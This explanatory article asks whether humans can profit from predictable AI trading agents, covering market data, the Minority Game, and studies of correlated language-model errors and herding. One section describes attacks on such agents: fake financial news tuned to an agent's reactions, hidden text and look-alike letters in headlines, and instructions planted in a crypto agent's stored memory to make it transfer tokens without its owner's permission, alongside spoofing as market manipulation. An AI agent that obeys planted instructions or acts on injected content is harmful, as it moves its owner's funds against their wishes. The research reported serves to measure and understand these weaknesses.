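# Can humans profit from the predictable behaviour of competing AI agents in markets?

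## What counts as an opening that a human can exploit?

An opening is a pattern in AI agents' behaviour from which someone who spots it can expect a profit after costs. Software now places a large share of the orders in financial markets, sets prices in online shops and bids for advertising space. An AI agent is software, simple or elaborate, that chooses and carries out such actions without a person approving each one. These agents increasingly deal with one another, and many learn from the same data. If that makes them predictable, people may be able to profit.

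### Four kinds of market agent

Rule-based trading programs, the oldest kind, follow instructions that a person wrote. For instance, when a pension fund wants to buy a million shares, its broker runs a program that spreads the purchase over the day in step with the usual trading volume, because one enormous order would drive up the price. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, calls this an execution algorithm in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* because people made the investment decision elsewhere, whereas a trading algorithm also picks the trade. The border with machine learning is blurry because a program may take one number, such as a forecast of the price a second from now, from a model trained on past data, while the rest of its logic stays fixed.

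Reinforcement-learning traders learn by trial and error from rewards. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, by the economist Goldstein, describes a common form called Q-learning. The program keeps a table that estimates what each action earns in each situation. After each trade, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the new result. If the entry is 10 cents, the latest trade earned 2 cents, and new results have a weight of one tenth, the entry becomes 9.2 cents, leaving aside what the next situation is worth. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another. The paper gives the example of a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Without anyone programming the rule, a market maker's program might learn that a buy order at the fifth-best price has worked best when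 the list of waiting orders is in a certain state.

Pricing and bidding bots mostly work outside the securities markets. An online shop's pricing bot might check a rival's price for the same kettle every hour and sell a little below it. A bidding bot does a similar job in auctions, often for advertising space. Either may follow fixed rules or learn.

The newest kind of agent is built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes such an agent as four connected parts: one takes in market information, one stores past experience, one reasons about what to do, and one sends the orders. A small investor might give one of these agents access to a brokerage account and ask it to read the company news each morning and trade on it.

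### How common they are

The firmest numbers come from exchanges and regulators, and they combine all kinds of automated trading. Algorithms accounted for 74% of transactions on Dutch capital markets, according to RegAlert's summary of AFM's *Algorithmic Trading* (2023). In India, they accounted for roughly 54% of cash trades in shares by value in February 2025, according to exchange data reported in Business Standard's *Trading with machine*. For Indian futures and options, NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over* cites exchange data showing that algorithms accounted for nearly 70% of trading in the year to March 2025.

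*Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, by two officials at India's securities regulator (Patankar and Rath, 2026), reports how many traders in India's equity derivatives market use algorithms. In the year to March 2026, 86% of foreign investors and 47% of firms trading their own money did. Among individuals the share was at most 15%, which is an overestimate because it includes people whose broker closed their positions automatically at the end of the day.

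None of this shows how many of the algorithms learn. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market players use which algorithms. In 2022, AFM examined a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms and found machine learning on a large scale but no reinforcement learning, though some firms said trading algorithms might use it in the near future. Brokers do use reinforcement learning to choose the size and timing of the pieces of a large order, according to *Summary and key findings from ESMA's TRV on AI in EU Securities*, a digest of work by the EU's securities regulator. It is not known how many brokers do this.

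Pricing and bidding bots are even harder to count. An exchange can record which orders came from an algorithm, but a shop has no duty to report how it sets its prices. No market-wide share comparable to the exchange figures is available for these bots.

The evidence on agents built on language models comes from surveys and claims, which need more care than the exchange data. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms have deployed AI agents and 93% of those give the agents autonomy. But these agents may be doing work other than trading, such as sorting customer emails. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread" and says people usually keep an approval step. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used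 AI, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, as The Stack reported. The 2026 edition asks about agents directly, and Burges Salmon (2026), a law firm, expected its results by the end of the year. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that some language-model agents trade with real money, but nobody has measured their share of any market.

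### Exploitability in a small game

An agent's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows its strategy can gain from it. Suppose a bot and a person each pick Left or Right in secret. If the picks match, the bot pays the person a dollar. If they differ, the person pays the bot a dollar. A bot that picks Left or Right at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, because the person can expect only to break even whatever they do.

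Now suppose the bot picks Left 60% of the time. A person who knows this picks Left every round, wins a dollar in about 60 rounds out of 100 and loses a dollar in the other 40. The average gain of 20 cents a round is the bot's exploitability. In general, a bot that picks Left at random with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1| dollars a round. The order of the picks matters too. A bot that strictly alternates between Left and Right also picks Left half the time, but it loses a dollar every round to anyone who notices the pattern.

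The definition assumes that the opponent already knows the bot's strategy, but in practice someone has to discover it. Over 100 rounds, luck alone typically moves the observed share of Lefts by about five percentage points, so it takes roughly 100 rounds for a ten-point tilt to begin to stand out. If the owner rewrites the bot after 150 rounds, that leaves about 50 rounds in which to exploit it, worth $10 before fees. A fee of 15 cents a round reduces this to $2.50. With a fee of 25 cents, the person loses money by playing, even though the bot is just as exploitable under the definition.

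Exploiting a bot is also risky. A person who picks Left every round is completely predictable, so a bot that learns could switch to Right and take a dollar a round until the person notices.

### Four ways to profit from a bot

The most straightforward opening is a price that the bot has got wrong. Trading against it is often called arbitrage, which strictly means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. A price may also be wrong only because of what the bot is about to do. If a pension fund's program will keep buying all afternoon, the noon price is too low, and someone who recognises the pattern can buy first and sell to the program later. The AFM warns that learning algorithms may get good at this, so other bots can exploit a fund's bot long before a person notices anything.

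A person can also provoke a reaction that the bot always gives. If a program raises its price whenever it sees a large buy order, someone who wants to sell can place such an order, wait for the price to rise, sell, and cancel the order. This is called spoofing. It is a form of manipulation, which means trading intended to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand, so the profit may be illegal even where it is easy. Profiting in the pension-fund example required no deception, because the program was going to buy anyway.

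A third method is to feed the agent false information, and agents that read the news are clearly vulnerable to this. In one test that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it according to how a trading agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In another test, look-alike letters and hidden text in a single day's headlines cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. These figures measure harm to the victim. An attacker profits only by holding a position that gains from the agent's mistake, and a small agent's mistake will hardly move the price.

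In a larger case in April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. AFM recounts that within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, and that the gain vanished before the White House denied the story. AFM blames trading models that took in the rumour, but does not separate their effect from that of human traders. Someone who knew the rumour was false could have sold near the top without deceiving anyone, so that trade belongs in the first category even though the post itself was false.

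The last way is to exploit a flaw in the agent's software. Some agents that trade cryptocurrency store messages and logs as long-term memory. Researchers whose work AFM cites planted instructions in those records that could make an agent transfer tokens without its owner's permission. A planted instruction changes what the agent is trying to do, whereas a fake headline leaves it trying to trade well on bad facts. The attacker also doesn't need the market to move.

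### The person and the tools

"Human" here nearly always means a person with tools. Even the Left-or-Right game requires a record of a hundred rounds, and real markets generate far more data than anyone can watch. Patankar and Rath report that in Indian equity derivatives, entities that used algorithms made 99% of the gross profit of foreign investors and of firms trading their own money. An entity counts as using algorithms if it placed even one algorithmic order in a year, so the figure doesn't show that the algorithms earned the money. But it does suggest that very few of the profitable professionals trade entirely by hand.

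An opening counts if the person contributes something to exploiting it, such as the idea that a certain bot has a habit, the judgment that a rumour is false, or the decision to stop. Software can do the watching and send the orders. But if a person leaves everything to a program, including the search for patterns, they only own another AI agent.

### What an opening has to survive

An opening must first be predictable. Goldstein notes that the strategies of reinforcement-learning traders are hard to foresee, because they respond to changing conditions and to what the program has tried before. Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents' decisions are not reliably repeatable even on identical inputs. Both kinds of agent could still offer an opening, because a bias is enough if someone can observe it often enough to be sure of it. The 60% bot, for example, was random in every round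 and still lost money.

An opening must also be large enough to leave a profit after costs, and many apparent openings are not. Patankar and Rath found that individuals in Indian equity derivatives lost about 720 billion rupees before costs in the year to March 2026. Transaction costs added about 250 billion, or roughly a third. Research on trading agents often doesn't show whether profits would survive such costs. Of the 80 systems in Xia and colleagues' core sample, all tested in real or simulated trading, only 47 came with explicit transaction costs.

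An opening must also last long enough for a person to act on it. The firms in AFM's 2022 sample mostly traded over extremely short horizons, where a person cannot compete. Business Standard makes the same point about the frantic last minutes before Indian derivatives expire. A person does have time to act on a pattern that plays out over an afternoon or a month. The tariff rumour left only minutes, which was enough for practically nobody except a trader who was already at the screen and knew what to believe.

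Finally, the opening has to last long enough for someone to find and use it. A learning agent may drop the habit that costs it money. The company behind a language model may update the model even if the trading firm using it changes nothing, as Ren and colleagues point out. Other traders may find the same pattern, and the profit shrinks as more of them use it, an effect known as crowding.

Tests on old data can make a short-lived or imaginary opening look durable, particularly with language models. In one study in the same survey, the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of language-model trading agents fell by 51 to 62% when the test moved past the end of the model's training data. For earlier periods, the training data may already have included what happened next. Replaying last year's news to learn how such an agent reacts can be misleading for the same reason.

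### Two rival expectations

Similar agents may leave openings for a human to exploit. In a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, mistakes tend to come at the same time and in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. AFM warns that high-frequency traders tuned to the same signals may herd, all taking the same side at once and pushing prices away from what the assets are worth. Someone outside the herd could then take the other side. The Minority Game is a mathematical model of this idea, in which whoever picks the less popular side wins.

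The other expectation is that competition closes these openings. A wrong price is an opportunity for every other agent too, and most of them will see it before a person does. AFM argues in the same study that models combining many sources can catch anomalies earlier, and that market makers with better forecasts can quote closer buying and selling prices. Some of the Indian figures are consistent with this. Ten firms earned 74.5% of the gross profit of all firms trading their own money, although Patankar and Rath observe that this roughly matches the ten firms' share of the trading.

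Both expectations can be right, in different markets or at different times. Competition corrects a price only if some agent recognises that the price is wrong, and an agent running on the same model as the ones that set it may well miss the error. Adding agents therefore corrects the price only if some of them differ from those already in the market.

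## Why can a crowd of similar agents be beaten by a few who differ?

When people compete for something limited, a popular choice can turn bad because it is popular. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In his model, 100 people decide each week whether to go on Thursday night, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

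No forecast of the bar's attendance can be right if everyone shares it. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes and it stays empty.

Arthur simulated the problem with 100 software agents. He gave each one a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each agent followed whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, although no agent was aiming for that number. Regular cycles soon disappeared because agents that spotted a cycle acted on it and broke it. These results depended on the agents having different rules. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60 people, all 100 agents would turn up every week.

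### The Minority Game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the bar problem to a choice between two sides. An odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. As a rough picture of a market, A could be buying and B selling. If most traders want to buy, the price rises and the few sellers get the better deal.

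The players see only which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy lists one choice for each possible recent history. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight possible histories, so there are 2⁸ = 256 strategies. Each player gets a few strategies at random, tracks how well each would have done, and plays the one with the best record.

At most 500 of 1,001 players can win a round. When the vote is lopsided, fewer players win and the average score falls. Challet and Zhang found that when players with different memory lengths competed, those with longer memories did better, up to a memory of about six rounds. They also replaced the worst players, one after another, with exact copies of the best. Eventually every player was a clone, and the votes became extremely lopsided, so strategies that had won against a varied population no longer helped once everyone used them. When each copy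 could instead have one of its strategies replaced by a new one, the votes became more even over time.

### Crowds and anti-crowds

Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, worked out how lopsided the votes will be. A crowd is the group of agents using a certain strategy at a given moment. Its anti-crowd is the group using the exact opposite strategy, which picks the other side in every situation. The two groups cancel each other out, so only the difference in their sizes moves the vote. If n agents use a strategy and n′ use its opposite, the variance of the number of agents choosing side A is

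σ² = ¼ × the sum of (n − n′)² over all pairs of opposite strategies.

A crowd of 30 adds only 1 to the variance when it faces an anti-crowd of 28, but 196 when it faces an anti-crowd of 2.

Short memories produce large crowds with little opposition. With a memory of two rounds, eight strategies represent the whole range, so 101 agents must share them. Many agents hold the strategy with the best record and use it at the same time, while hardly anyone uses its opposite. If each agent has two strategies, the theory's formulas give a standard deviation of about 10 to 14 agents in the number voting for one side, compared with 5 if everyone tossed a coin. With a memory of five or six rounds, the crowds and anti-crowds are closer in size, and the votes split more evenly than they would with coin tosses.

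A crowd of similar agents can leave opportunities for agents who differ. Johnson, Hui and colleagues, in *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, mixed agents that remembered three rounds with agents that remembered six. The agents with the longer memory won more than half their rounds on average, as long as they made up no more than about 55% of the population. They exploited patterns that the other agents created but couldn't detect. Yip, Lo and colleagues, in *Enhanced Winning in a Competing Population by Random Participation*, found that an agent in a crowded game can also gain an edge by playing only in randomly chosen rounds.

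People can exploit these crowds too. In *The Interactive Minority Game* (Laureti, Ruch and colleagues, 2003), hundreds of volunteers each played the minority game online against 94 software agents. In the three easier markets, where the agents remembered two to four rounds, the human almost always finished first. In the two easiest, people played as if they remembered one more round than the agents. In the two hardest markets, where the agents remembered six rounds or had a mixture of memory lengths, most people finished in the lower half.

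These bots were far simpler than today's, and the game had no trading fees. Still, the game tested the idea directly, and humans lost their advantage when the crowds disappeared. In the easiest market, a skilled player profited and also raised the bots' average score, because betting against the crowd made the votes less lopsided.

### When the stronger model becomes the crowd

Suppose some agents run a strong model that can detect what the others are about to do. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) derives how common the strong model can become before its advantage turns into a loss. In the paper's version of the Minority Game, winners get +1 and losers get −1.

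Let f be the share of agents that run the strong model. After any given history, the weak agents favour one side, say A, and each picks it with probability ½ + ε. Each strong agent picks the other side, B, with probability q, which measures how reliable the strong model is.

Now count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The average weak agent's vote is 2ε, and the average strong agent's vote is −(2q − 1). Weighting each by its share of the population gives the average vote:

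D = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While D is positive, most agents are on A, so B wins and the strong agents profit. As f rises, D falls, and it reaches zero when the share of strong agents is

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

If ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the weak agents pick A 60% of the time, like the bot that favoured Left in the matching game described earlier. The threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The table gives the expected votes in a population of about 1,000.

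| Strong agents | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winning side | Average strong agent | Average weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 560 | 440 | B | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 | Evenly balanced | About 0 | About 0 |
| 500 | 400 | 600 | A | −0.6 | +0.2 |

When half the agents are strong, the strong agents still predict the weak ones correctly. They lose because 400 of them choose B, where they join 200 weak agents and make B the majority. With a better model, where q is 0.9, each strong agent would lose 0.8 a round instead of 0.6.

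The paper does not consider an outsider, but its model implies that one could do very well. When half the agents are strong and half are weak, a lone person who always picked A, the side the strong agents avoid, would win nearly every round and earn about +1. The weak agents earn only +0.2 because they pick A just 60% of the time. The person would need to know which side the strong agents will pick, but would not need to predict the weak agents better than the strong model does.

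This inference would often fail in a small population, because chance would make B the winning side. The formula also holds ε and q fixed, so it describes play before the agents adapt. If many outsiders chose A, they would become a crowd themselves.

### Sharing the winning side

The strong agents could avoid the loss by splitting up. In the example with 500 of each kind, 200 weak agents are on B, so almost 300 strong agents can join them before B becomes the majority. If that many do, about 300 strong agents win and 200 lose, for an average of +0.2. Chong and colleagues call this the sharing case. Above the threshold, the average strong agent earns 2ε(1 − f)/f. This amount doesn't depend on the reliability q, so a better model would not increase it. The outsider can no longer profit either, because one more person on B would make it the majority.

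The agents struggle to decide who takes the losing side because they move simultaneously and cannot communicate. They could take turns if they were able to coordinate, or each could sometimes ignore its reasoning and toss a coin.

Coin tossing works only at the right rate. If each strong agent tosses a coin in a fraction r of rounds, the group's pull towards B shrinks from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). For B to remain the minority side, r must be greater than

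1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f).

When half the agents are strong, the strong agents must toss a coin more than two thirds of the time. When 80% are strong, they must do so about 92% of the time, and they earn at most 0.05 a round. If only 10% are strong, they don't need to toss a coin at all, and doing so two thirds of the time would cut their profit from 0.6 to 0.2.

A fixed rate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With r at 30%, the threshold rises from 25% to about 32%, and the loss at a share of one half shrinks from 0.6 to 0.42. An agent would have to know how many others run its model to choose the right rate, and a trading firm generally can't see that.

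### A small test with language models

Chong and colleagues then tested which case language models resemble. Eleven agents played the game, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong model and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. The researchers analysed the last 50 of the 100 rounds in each run.

A single strong agent did 0.11 points a round better than the weak ones but still lost 0.13 points a round. With two or three strong agents, the advantage was gone. With six, the strong agents did 0.33 points a round worse than the weak ones. For six strong agents, the herding formula predicts a difference of −0.30 and the sharing formula predicts +0.36, so these agents were herding. The advantage disappeared when strong agents made up about 13% of the group, close to the 14% that the researchers calculated from the models'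 measured behaviour.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each setting had only one to three runs and the 95% range for the predicted threshold was 0.07 to 0.25. The single agent's advantage of 0.11 was smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The test also gives only weak evidence that the strong model was predicting the weak one's choices. Six agents out of eleven are a majority whichever side they choose, so any habit that leads them to the same side would make them lose. A control calculation with a shared rule that ignores the weak agents predicts −0.28, almost the same as the herding formula. The cause hardly matters to an outsider, who could exploit the shared habit either way.

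The researchers also gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. This made the strong agents act less alike at two of the three shares where the researchers could compare them, but it did not restore their advantage. Few choices followed the number. One simple rule is to pick A whenever the number is below one half. The strong agents' choices fitted that rule 58% of the time, against 50% by chance.

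### Can copies of a model choose differently?

The agents in that test were not told who else was playing, so perhaps they had no reason to expect copies of themselves. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave agents a direct reason to differ. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner, and others earned one for differing. Each model's partner was an independent copy of itself.

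| Instruction | Copies of a model agreed | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 4% |

The models responded to the incentive, but their answers were much more uniform to begin with. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy, choosing something obscure, but copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect. Models differed more when they were told to list many answers and pick one at random, or when they were run at a higher temperature, a setting that makes their text more random. People were still better at differing, even when the models' temperature was extreme.

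Models differed widely around the 27% average. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, while copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only 12% of the time. The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think so. It tested 13 models in one-shot games, telling each that it was playing against copies of itself. In two-player games, two leading models consistently beat the Nash equilibrium, the benchmark in which no player can gain by changing its choice alone. But performance fell substantially with four or more agents, and a market has many more than four.

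Agents can also fall into different roles without coordinating well. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 versions of the El Farol problem, in which three or four agents decided whether to request a limited resource. The agents split into three groups, which the paper calls tribes. About 48% made requests in most rounds, 25% rarely did, and 27% were in between and got the resource most efficiently. In runs with four agents and room for two, large models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and small models in 53.8%, compared with the 31.25% expected if each agent had decided by an independent coin toss.

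"Tribes" is too strong a word, because the agents did not communicate and the three types come from a statistical grouping of 154 agents pooled across all the runs. Many agents also had instructions to be optimistic, cautious or contrarian, which strongly affected their type. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that differences in these instructions may explain part of the gap between large and small models. Their figures are also hard to reconcile: 19 of 20 large-model agents in one set of four-agent runs belonged to the middle type, which on average contributed to overload in only 21% of rounds.

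If the 72.5% figure is right, however, exploiting these agents would have taken no skill. The game gives +1 for staying away from an overloaded system and −1 for staying away when there was room. An extra player who always stayed away would have averaged +0.45 per round.

Opposing camps would be harder to exploit, because they act as crowd and anti-crowd. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* describes such camps among seven small language models in a 2026 experiment. Overload became rare once the resource was large enough for a whole camp to use it at once.

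### How far do markets resemble this game?

The Minority Game settles every round immediately, but a trader's profit depends on what the price does next. Johnson and Hui (2003), in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks*, point out that investors would not define winning as being in the minority at a given moment. If most traders buy in the morning and even more buy in the afternoon, the morning buyers are in the majority and still make money. Someone who buys ahead of a pension fund's purchases profits in the same way.

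Going against the crowd is profitable when the crowd has pushed the price too far and the price then reverses. The trader who sold near the top during the tariff rumour did this. The original game can't show when the price will reverse, because its assets have no underlying value for the price to return to. Its players also all have equal weight, whereas a large trader in a real market moves the price against themselves.

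*Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* examines a game that rewards the minority in some rounds and the majority in others. The game keeps the typical behaviour of the Minority Game as long as the minority wins more than about half the time. Below that, it behaves like a game that rewards following the majority.

Knowing that many agents will act together is valuable in both kinds of market. It is profitable to buy before the agents if they will keep buying, but to sell to them if they have nearly finished. Someone who sells too early loses money for as long as the agents keep buying, even if the price is already too high.

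## Do AI agents make the same mistakes at the same time?

Agents give others a chance to profit when their mistakes don't cancel out. In the Minority Game, this always happens when agents have few strategies to choose from. It could also happen with language models, because they learn from much the same text, their developers train them in similar ways, and they often read the same news when they trade.

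Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in a financial setting. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, they measured how similarly seven language models trade, then put language models into a simulated market.

### Splitting a trade in two

Ross and colleagues start from the gap between what an asset is worth and what it costs. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, the gap is $20, and anyone who buys helps to close it. They write each agent's order as

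a = λG + r,

where G is the gap, λ is the number of shares the agent usually buys per dollar of gap, and r is whatever is left over. To find λ, they fit a straight line to the agent's orders in many situations. Suppose an agent usually buys 1.25 shares per dollar of gap. A gap of $20 should lead it to buy 25 shares, so if it buys 31, the residual r is 6.

A residual isn't necessarily a mistake. The agent may have had a good reason to buy extra shares, such as a rising price or an analyst's enthusiasm. But residuals move the price for reasons unrelated to the gap, so it matters whether they cancel out.

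Suppose there are N agents, each residual has variance σ², and any two residuals have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average residual:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term on the right shrinks as more agents join. The second term, the variance floor, doesn't contain N, so adding agents never removes it.

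In the experiment, a single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to larger groups.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average residual | The same if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

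Ten agents have a little over half the variance of one, but a hundred have barely less than ten. Ross and colleagues checked the formula only on groups of two to eight models, so the figures for ten and a hundred are extrapolations.

Dividing 0.021 by 0.010 gives 2.1. In other words, an unlimited crowd of these models is worth about two independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use the same idea to calculate an effective number of forecasters:

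N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In one experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered questions in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on which answer is right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, making the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Varying the number of copies from five to forty made almost no difference.

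### Do better models agree more?

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios to see which ones behave alike. The scenarios differed in the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part explained by the gap, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. This held whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that buying models from several companies doesn't address the main cause of the correlation.

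The finding about providers is weak because the paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most four of the 21 pairs could share a provider. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 350 models, found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, the figure would be 33%.

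In both studies, better models had more in common. The evidence from trading is limited because each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect all six. Most of the models were also small, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The pattern could also have a less worrying explanation. Two strong models might have similar residuals simply because both respond sensibly to the price trend and the analysts' views, while weak models give more erratic answers, which don't correlate.

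A higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor either, because the floor also depends on the size of the residuals. If ρ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² halves from 0.02 to 0.01, the floor stays at 0.006. Ross and colleagues show that the correlation rises with capability, but they don't show that the floor does, and they acknowledge that better reasoning could shrink the residuals.

A flawed test can also make agreement look like shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* examined 37 models in 2024 on a test of more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. But some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. Likewise, when every model disagrees with the market price, the models may be right.

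Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference training. Developers often add this step after a model has learned to imitate examples of good answers, so that it favours the answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, the step raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. The large version's accuracy also rose by ten percentage points, so a trading firm would be unlikely to skip this step.

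Errors were somewhat less correlated when the agents varied. The errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Telling ten copies of the same model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more correlated than they would be on other questions.

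### From test questions to forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The events had already happened, but the models saw only each question and its background. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research.

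The 0.77 correlation exaggerates how much the models had in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who put 50% on every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake.

A shared bias is more useful to a trader, and Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. The site's human forecasters did much better as a group. Their Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. If models like these had set the prices in a betting market, someone who followed the human forecasts could have bet against them profitably. An agent that searched the news before answering might be harder to profit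 from.

People may share the models' biases, though. The models' forecasts were too high or too low on much the same subjects as the forecasts people made on the site before ChatGPT appeared. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five subjects, but it matters because a person who makes the same mistake as the agents can't profit by trading against it.

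Language models also agree with one another more closely than people do about stock-market returns. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' expectations of long-run returns with those of small investors. The investors' answers had a standard deviation of 3.96 percentage points a year, against 0.87 for the models. The models also agreed that funds chosen on environmental, social and governance grounds would earn only 0.2 points a year less than the market, while the investors expected a shortfall of almost 2 points. An error in these long-run forecasts could take ten years to show up.

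Shorter-term predictions also overlap. *AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) found that eight language models' stock-price predictions moved together, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

Someone who spots a mistake that every model makes can profit from it only if the models trade enough for the mistake to affect the price, or if they will soon act on it. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared language models with prediction markets and found only a modest correlation, from 0.19 to 0.41, between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's. Much of what the models got wrong was therefore not reflected in market prices.

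### Accurate signals and false commentary

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in which language models controlled some of the traders. The other traders, called noise traders, bought and sold at random. A market maker quoted prices to both groups. The market had one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. After each round, the price rose if the traders had bought more than they sold, and fell if they had sold more.

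Each language-model agent saw the current price, recent prices, its own holdings and an imprecise estimate of the asset's true value. In each simulation, all of these agents ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

The more language-model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. The gap was smaller for models that responded to it more strongly. Gemini bought about 1.5 shares per dollar of gap, and Sonnet about 1.15. Similar behaviour was useful here because the agents were all responding to a roughly correct estimate, and it left little for an outsider to exploit.

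This test was easy because the agents received an estimate of the true value, which real traders would have to work out for themselves. But *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar result from another experiment. Language-model traders kept prices close to the asset's underlying value in markets where human players have often produced bubbles and crashes. The models' final wealth also varied less than people's did.

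Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read each round. In one version, the comments pointed in no consistent direction, and the models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

This false commentary reversed the benefit. With only language-model traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction under the mixed commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under the false commentary. Sonnet did worse than chance, although it is the most capable of the three on general tests.

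The agents had no way to check the comments and had instructions to act on them, so the result partly measures obedience. Real news is also rarely unanimous for long, and the researchers ran each version only three times. But when Wang and Saxena gave three newer models from different companies a position in a share and showed them a single fake headline, all three sold everything. They did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 2000.

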